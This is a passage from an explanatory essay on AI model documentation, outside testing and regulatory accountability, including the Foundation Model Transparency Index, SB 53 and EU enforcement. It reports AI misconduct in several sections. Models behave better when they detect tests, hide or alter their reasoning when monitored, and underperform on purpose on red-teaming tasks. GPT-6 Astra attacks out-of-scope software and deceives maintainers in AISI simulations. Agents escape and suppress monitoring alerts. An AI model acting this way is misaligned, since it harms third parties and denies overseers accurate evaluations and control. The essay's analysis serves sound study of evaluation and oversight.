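Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it may have affected one of Astra's results. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help) with prompts designed to work on earlier OpenAI models, and it acknowledges that those models' lower scores were therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data for Astra. That is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove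 the advantage Astra had because the prompts were designed for earlier models.

The remedy is to test all the models on requests chosen without regard to how any of them had answered. For Alder Chat, Larkfield could take a random sample of real conversations, with the users' permission, and count how often the model gave help it should have refused. This would take many more conversations, since few people ask a chatbot for help stalking someone.

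### When the model notices the test

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can make an honest record badly misleading. Suppose Alder Chat refuses 99% of the stalking requests when it suspects a test and 75% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of cases, its overall refusal rate is

0.99*a* + 0.75(1 − *a*)

The model suspects a test in 96% of Larkfield's blunt requests, so it refuses 98% of them. It suspects a test in 71% of the customer's more natural requests, so it refuses 92% of those. Both measurements are correct, but the model would refuse a real stalker only 75% of the time if the stalker's messages never looked like a test.

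Researchers often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. The company revised Astra's system card six days after the model's release to stress that it measured only the metagaming that Astra wrote down. A model may notice a test without writing about it.

Astra's reasoning is a less dependable guide to its behavior than its predecessors' was. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI instructed its models to alter their own reasoning in more than 13,000 tasks. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When told that OpenAI was monitoring its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less. These results show what Astra can do when prompted,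 but not that it hides its reasoning in normal use.

The trend seems to have continued with the next release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. He also notes that OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. His best guess is that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on them. That is possible, but the tests also differed, which could by itself explain the disagreement.

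Deliberate underperformance on a test matters as much as faked good behaviour, because it may lead a developer to conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs reports that OpenAI discovered Astra underperforming in safety research tasks, such as searching for weaknesses in other systems, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The news came in November 2026, two months after OpenAI published the system card.

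Making a test undetectable is difficult. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified one of the people running it, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

A more practical check is to vary how obvious the test is. The customer could write each stalking request in two forms, one blunt and the other buried in a long conversation about a break-up, and compare the refusal rates. A large difference would be a warning that the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, although the longer version might also be harder to recognise as harmful. Developers can go further by comparing test results with what their monitoring finds in real use, and a record could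 report both figures.

### Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra

All these difficulties affect the most prominent disagreement so far between a developer's description of its model and an outsider's test. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" at release. Campsie and colleagues cite this phrase as an example of a claim that is much harder to compare than a test score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) more specifically described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

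On September 28, AISI published nearly the opposite result. In 29.2% of runs in simulated security exercises, Astra completed an attack on outside software that nobody had asked it to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

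| | OpenAI's simulation | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | More than 54,000 internal coding tasks | 100 scenarios written for the purpose, with five runs of each |
| What counted | Flags for more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour | A complete attack on a target outside the exercise |
| Result | About half as many flags for Astra as for Sol | 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol |

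In AISI's test, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), each scenario gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise and a list of the networks it was allowed to attack. In most scenarios, Astra began with a summary of its earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the networks and the outside world, so Astra couldn't affect any real system.

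In the worst runs, Astra tried to solve the exercise by tampering with a piece of public software that the target relied on. It created false identities, misled the software's maintainers and tried to get malicious code accepted.

AISI tested Astra before its public release and with its cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking, switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that leaving them on would have hidden what the model attempts when nothing stops it. Souly and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. The 29.2% therefore describes the model's tendencies in a particular kind of situation, and a customer using the finished product should expect far fewer completed attacks.

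The difference between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. The five runs of each scenario aren't independent, but even if each scenario were counted only once, the difference would be more than four times its standard error.

The choice of scenarios matters more. AISI designed them to provoke this behaviour after seeing similar behaviour in real incidents, so the rate would be much lower across ordinary tasks. Some follow-up experiments used only the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests. If the headline figure covers all 100 scenarios, leaving out those ten would lower it only to about 27%.

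In follow-up experiments, AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, and completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the original behaviour may therefore have depended on a gap in the rules. The four attacks that still occurred are harder to excuse because the instructions now ruled out anything not listed.

Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of the runs in those ten scenarios, while the two older models never asked. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of the runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no and prevented some of the attacks. But many companies run agents with nobody watching, and such automated replies are common in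 tests.

Souly and colleagues think the main weakness is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. Its reasoning often included doubts about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave those doubts as a reason to go ahead. They believe this may explain part of the increase over earlier models. They are still concerned because Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. For example, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it miscounted the length as 63. They add that attacking a simulated target is still a failure to follow instructions if the instructions put that target off limits.

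Some evidence suggests that such behaviour can also occur outside simulations. AISI has reported that during one of its routine tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted the same general kind of attack on real people and organisations. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as an artefact of the simulation, though it doesn't show what Astra would do.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered AISI's September finding directly, but its system card did include results from an earlier version of AISI's test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the launch announcement, which far more people read, left out these outside findings. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had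 built after training Astra. Those tests are better evidence, because a developer may have trained a model on situations similar to those in an older test.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. OpenAI evidently thought this kind of failure serious enough to cancel a release.

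Whether the two assessments conflict depends on which of OpenAI's claims is compared with AISI's result. The coding-task result is compatible with it, because a model can cause half as much trouble as its predecessor in everyday work and still behave worse in a rare situation where every permitted route has failed. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol, and AISI's headline figure counts only completed attacks. In some runs, Sol may have been nearly as inclined to attack but unable to finish.

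OpenAI's more general claim, that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, does conflict with AISI's finding. Socket quotes an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. That test and AISI's both concern a model exceeding its limits during security work, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. Both results may be correct for the situations tested, but then neither supports a general claim about scope. OpenAI could have avoided the conflict by naming the kinds of task on which Astra had improved.

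A company that wants Astra to write code under supervision can reasonably give more weight to OpenAI's figures. If a company plans to run it unattended overnight on a hard security problem, that use is closer to AISI's scenarios, and the company should at least turn off the internet connection and state that anything not listed is out of bounds.

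## Whether disclosure makes developers more accountable

Disclosure makes a developer accountable only if someone can impose a consequence that the developer would rather avoid. A company that reads AISI's findings on Astra can protect itself by turning off the model's internet connection, but doing so doesn't oblige OpenAI to change anything.

### From a published entry to a changed model

Consider the customer who found that Alder Chat refused 92% of her stalking requests, when its record promised 98%. Before her discovery can make the model safer, four things have to happen:

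1. Someone reads the entry.
2. That person can compare it with something, such as a test, a rival model or an earlier promise.
3. That person, or someone they can persuade, has the power to act.
4. Larkfield changes what it does.

Even if each of the four steps had an independent 80% chance of succeeding, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Adding fields to the record won't help if the obstacle is a regulator with no staff.

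Larkfield's managers may also improve the refusal rate before release if they know they will have to publish it. Outsiders would never see this effect, so it would not show up in a count of fines and complaints. But the managers have little reason to improve the rate unless they expect someone to read the record and react.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that a company should start from the decision its reader has to make. Wallace works at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that published draft recommendations earlier in 2026 on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial and other public reports. Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the Partnership. Allison-Hope and Wallace name four kinds of reader, and the last column of the table below shows how their idea applies to Alder Chat.

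| Reader | What the reader has to decide | An entry that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Where to put money | Who at Larkfield is responsible for risk |
| Government | Which rules to write, and when to enforce them | The finding on Harbour Range 1 and the action that followed |
| Campaign group | Whose interests need defending | Where the conversations in Larkfield Dialogues 3 came from |
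| AI researcher | Which safety problems to work on | Prompts, harness and logs |

Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decision. The name of whoever ran the Mendcode test is probably material to a buyer choosing between Alder Chat and a rival, but hardly matters to an investor. They add that companies often describe their programmes when readers would learn more from a plain account of the main risks.

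This advice is sensible, but it comes from experience with sustainability reports, not from a study of what readers of AI documentation do. Following it also doesn't require a separate report for every reader. The EU's Model Documentation Form already marks which recipient gets which entry, and software could show an investor and a researcher different parts of the same record.

Finding the information is hard even for specialists. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of six AI companies for answers to 100 questions, then had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found more than the researchers did on 13 questions per company, and the researchers found more than the agent did on eight. The researchers had spent weeks searching, so a customer with only an afternoon would probably miss far more.

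### Scoring companies in public

Researchers can also read and compare the documentation for everyone and publish scores. A team from several American universities has done this since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) At the launch, one of its creators, Rishi Bommasani, hoped that companies would be motivated to disclose more by seeing how they compared with competitors, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

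The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. For instance, a company gets a point for naming the models it derived its own from, and another for publishing its risk thresholds. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what counts as a sufficient answer, and an example.

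Two researchers score every indicator independently and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. They then sent each company its results and let it correct or add to them, which raised the average from about 31 to 40.69. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the exercise.

A developer can earn a point without readers learning the fact in question. For example, a developer that trains on rented computers may not know how much energy they used. It can still earn the point for energy by saying so and naming the supplier that has the figure, which is fair to the developer but leaves the public without the figure.

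| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the information | Researchers searched public documents | Companies wrote reports | Seven companies wrote reports; researchers searched for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that public scoring can get companies to disclose more. On average, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators. If each earned a point, the average score would have been about 41 without them, not far above the 2023 figure. Several companies disclosed for the first time how much computation they used for training. Some other disclosures were less revealing, such as statements that a company hadn't used human labour to create its data.

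The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers made many indicators stricter because companies had been earning points for useless answers, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Even that figure isn't directly comparable with 58, because five of the companies scored in 2024 had dropped out.

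Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 and that Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

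Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company declined because it was too busy, and another because it didn't consider itself an AI developer. A score can shame a company only if its managers care about the ranking, and the companies that refused to submit a report apparently suffered little for it.

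A third company told the researchers that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to other businesses. On the indicators about data, computing and training methods, they and Amazon earned about five times as many points, on average, as the companies that sell partly or wholly to consumers.

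Customers' bargaining power could explain some of this, since a bank, unlike someone using a free chatbot, can refuse to sign a contract until its supplier answers its questions. But all four companies also wrote their own reports for the Index, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Amazon's total was also only middling. These results don't show how much of the disclosure is due to customers and how much to each company's choice to cooperate.

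No company, not even IBM with its score of 95, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, although this overlap matters a great deal for test results. Larkfield needed only one line to report it for Alder Chat.

### High scores and missing summaries

IBM's Index score of 95 was for Granite 3.3. By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found no EU training-content summary for four of IBM's later Granite models that it thought needed one. xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last in the Index, had published summaries, but neither company's were very good.

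The Index measured whether IBM had answered 100 questions about one model, partly in a report IBM wrote for the Index, while the lab looked for one particular legal document about other models. IBM may have published much of the same information elsewhere, or put the summaries where the lab didn't find them.

The lab's list also needs some caution because it includes Palmyra X5, the model that gave Writer second place in the Index. Writer had already chosen Palmyra X5 as its flagship in May 2025, before the EU duty began, so the model's summary may not be due until August 2027.

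Stanford HAI reports that xAI and Midjourney had shared nothing about the data behind the models it scored. The summaries that followed are more likely the result of a legal duty with a fixed template than of embarrassment at being at the bottom of a public ranking.

Neither measure shows whether a company behaves well. A developer could earn the Index's point for risk thresholds by publishing reckless ones, and an excellent summary could describe data that the developer had no right to use. Someone else has to judge what the developer disclosed and act on it.

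### Laws that rely on companies' own frameworks

California's attorney general can now act when a large AI developer breaks a safety promise. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires these developers to publish and follow frameworks explaining how they will prevent catastrophes. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a catastrophe under the law as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance.

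*California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) explains that SB 53 is a reduced version of an earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, each company decides what to promise. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can yet judge how it works.

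The penalties under SB 53 are small for the companies it covers. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

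The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the system card with the framework. It alleged that the High level required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Violating the framework could also be illegal under SB 53.

OpenAI denied this. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and argued that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the system card. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

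The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing a model under it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the rule clear.

OpenAI may have always intended this reading of the framework, but it was not consistently cautious. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it wasn't sure the model fell below the threshold, but it left out the autonomy safeguards even though it was unsure about autonomy too. If the framework had included a decision rule for uncertain cases, like the one in Larkfield's entry for Harbour Range 1, there would have been much less to argue about.

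Two steps in the chain clearly worked, since outsiders read both documents and could compare them. It is harder to tell whether anyone with power acted. Nolan reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, experts questioned whether the company had properly applied the same kind of safeguard to models it used internally.

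Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's side, describes similar disputes at other companies. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9% and argued that the rule didn't cover coding models. California's law wasn't yet in force, so the state couldn't use it to enforce the rule.

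### California's lawsuit

A more serious case followed in November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), objected that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

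The state didn't need a special disclosure law to use OpenAI's published assurances against it. This gives any developer a reason to be careful about what it writes in a system card. But an attack on another company prompted the lawsuit, and the assurances were already public. If no one had noticed the attack, a careful reader of OpenAI's documents would have had no reason to doubt the assurances.

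Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI published rules for disclosing such incidents and promised to favour openness when unsure how much an incident mattered.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop. A regulator who can demand internal records has much more power than a member of the public, but only if the company hands them over.

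If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the practices in question. Neither a low Index score nor a watchdog's accusation can force a company to change its conduct.

### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission has had similar power over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and issue fines.

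The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Some asked developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The rest went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-content summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

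When the AI Office requests information from a company, it has to warn that it can fine the company for false, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't sufficient, it can evaluate the model. These powers make a private answer more reliable than a public summary that nobody has questioned, though only officials get to read the private answer.

The number of published summaries grew from a handful to 80 during 2026, the strongest sign so far that the law changed what companies publish. But companies also released new models that year, and the researchers counting summaries had more time to find them, so the requests can't account for the whole increase. Many companies had published their summaries before the requests went out, perhaps because they expected enforcement.

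By late November, the reported steps were still requests for information. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents, including their number and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The same newsletter summarises an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results. An official who receives the figure 2.4 × 10²⁵ for the computing used to train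 Alder Chat cannot easily tell whether Larkfield left out a third of the total.

Politics may also affect how firmly the Commission acts. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. One campaigner she interviewed thought the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years.

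*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten. A company that gave a misleading answer in 2026 could therefore still be fined in the 2030s, though a fine that late would do little for people using the model today.

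People outside the AI Office can help it choose where to look. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. Larkfield's customer could report her 184 refusals to the Office if Larkfield ignored her, and an employee could report what people outside the company can't see.

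### Objections and replies

Critics of disclosure rules worry that companies will complete every field without revealing anything useful. There is plenty of evidence for this, including vague EU summaries and an old Index indicator under which companies could earn a point for answering "text generation". The researchers have since asked harder questions, and a company now earns the point only if it lists the abilities it specifically trained for in post-training.

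Harder questions make it difficult to compare scores from one year to the next. Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend consistent methods and categories for this reason, but keeping a bad question for the sake of consistency would be worse. When researchers revise the Index again, they could score companies on both the old and new indicators for one year. This would take more time, but it would show how much of any fall in scores came from the change in questions.

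Box-ticking is a deeper problem when a company writes its own requirements. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework that was much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed this framework. Gallagher prefers the model used in American accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body.

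Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, sees SB 53's flexibility as an advantage because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to settle on the best standards. He is probably right about technical details such as which cyber test to use. It should be easier to agree on what every framework must contain, such as a decision rule for uncertain results and the name of the person who decides.

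Critics also complain that companies disclose what flatters them or does them no harm. In the 2025 Index, the average company earned 49% of the points on how people use its models and 27% of those on how it built them. Nine of the 13 companies named their computing provider, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points on data, computing and methods. Companies can still be selective when they answer a fixed list of questions, but readers can see what they left out.

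The burden of documentation is a fair concern for small developers. The Index gave companies four weeks to answer its 100 questions, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes models couldn't reasonably do the same. But openness so far hasn't been limited to the largest companies, since Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google and scored much higher. Laws can also limit the burden, as SB 53 does by covering only large developers. A fine-tuner can link to the original developer's record for most of the answers.

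Trade secrets explain only part of what companies withhold. IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data and let third parties such as auditors see the data itself, perhaps because it had less to lose than a company whose main product is the most capable model on the market. But protecting trade secrets can't easily explain why no company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

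The objection that worries me-too imitators least and careful companies most is that disclosure punishes candour.

Critics can use a company's reports of its own failures as evidence against it, but they find little to quote in vague wording copied from rivals. In his complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research on how models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

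Strict promises can have a similar effect inside a company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But if an honest finding has burdensome consequences, a company has a reason to test less thoroughly or promise less next time.

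Developers also take legal risks when they withhold information. The EU sent its requests about missing summaries to companies that had neither published one nor talked to the AI Office, so cooperation seems to have spared others a formal demand, at least for a while. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the full extent of its problems, and OpenAI might have weakened that part of his case by reporting them sooner.

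Penalties can be set so that honesty is the cheaper choice. Suppose Larkfield discovers a serious fault in Alder Chat. It would pay a fine *R* if it reported the fault and *H* if it hid the fault and someone found out, which has a probability of *q*. Hiding the fault is cheaper on average if

*qH* < *R*

If a hidden fault has a 20% chance of being discovered, and the fine is $1 million whether the fault is discovered or reported, hiding it costs the developer an average of $200,000 and reporting it costs the full $1 million. SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, so a regulator would have to keep the fine for a reported fault below $200,000 to make reporting cheaper. The regulator would also need to know who found the fault first, which a dated change log like the one in Astra's system card would help to establish.
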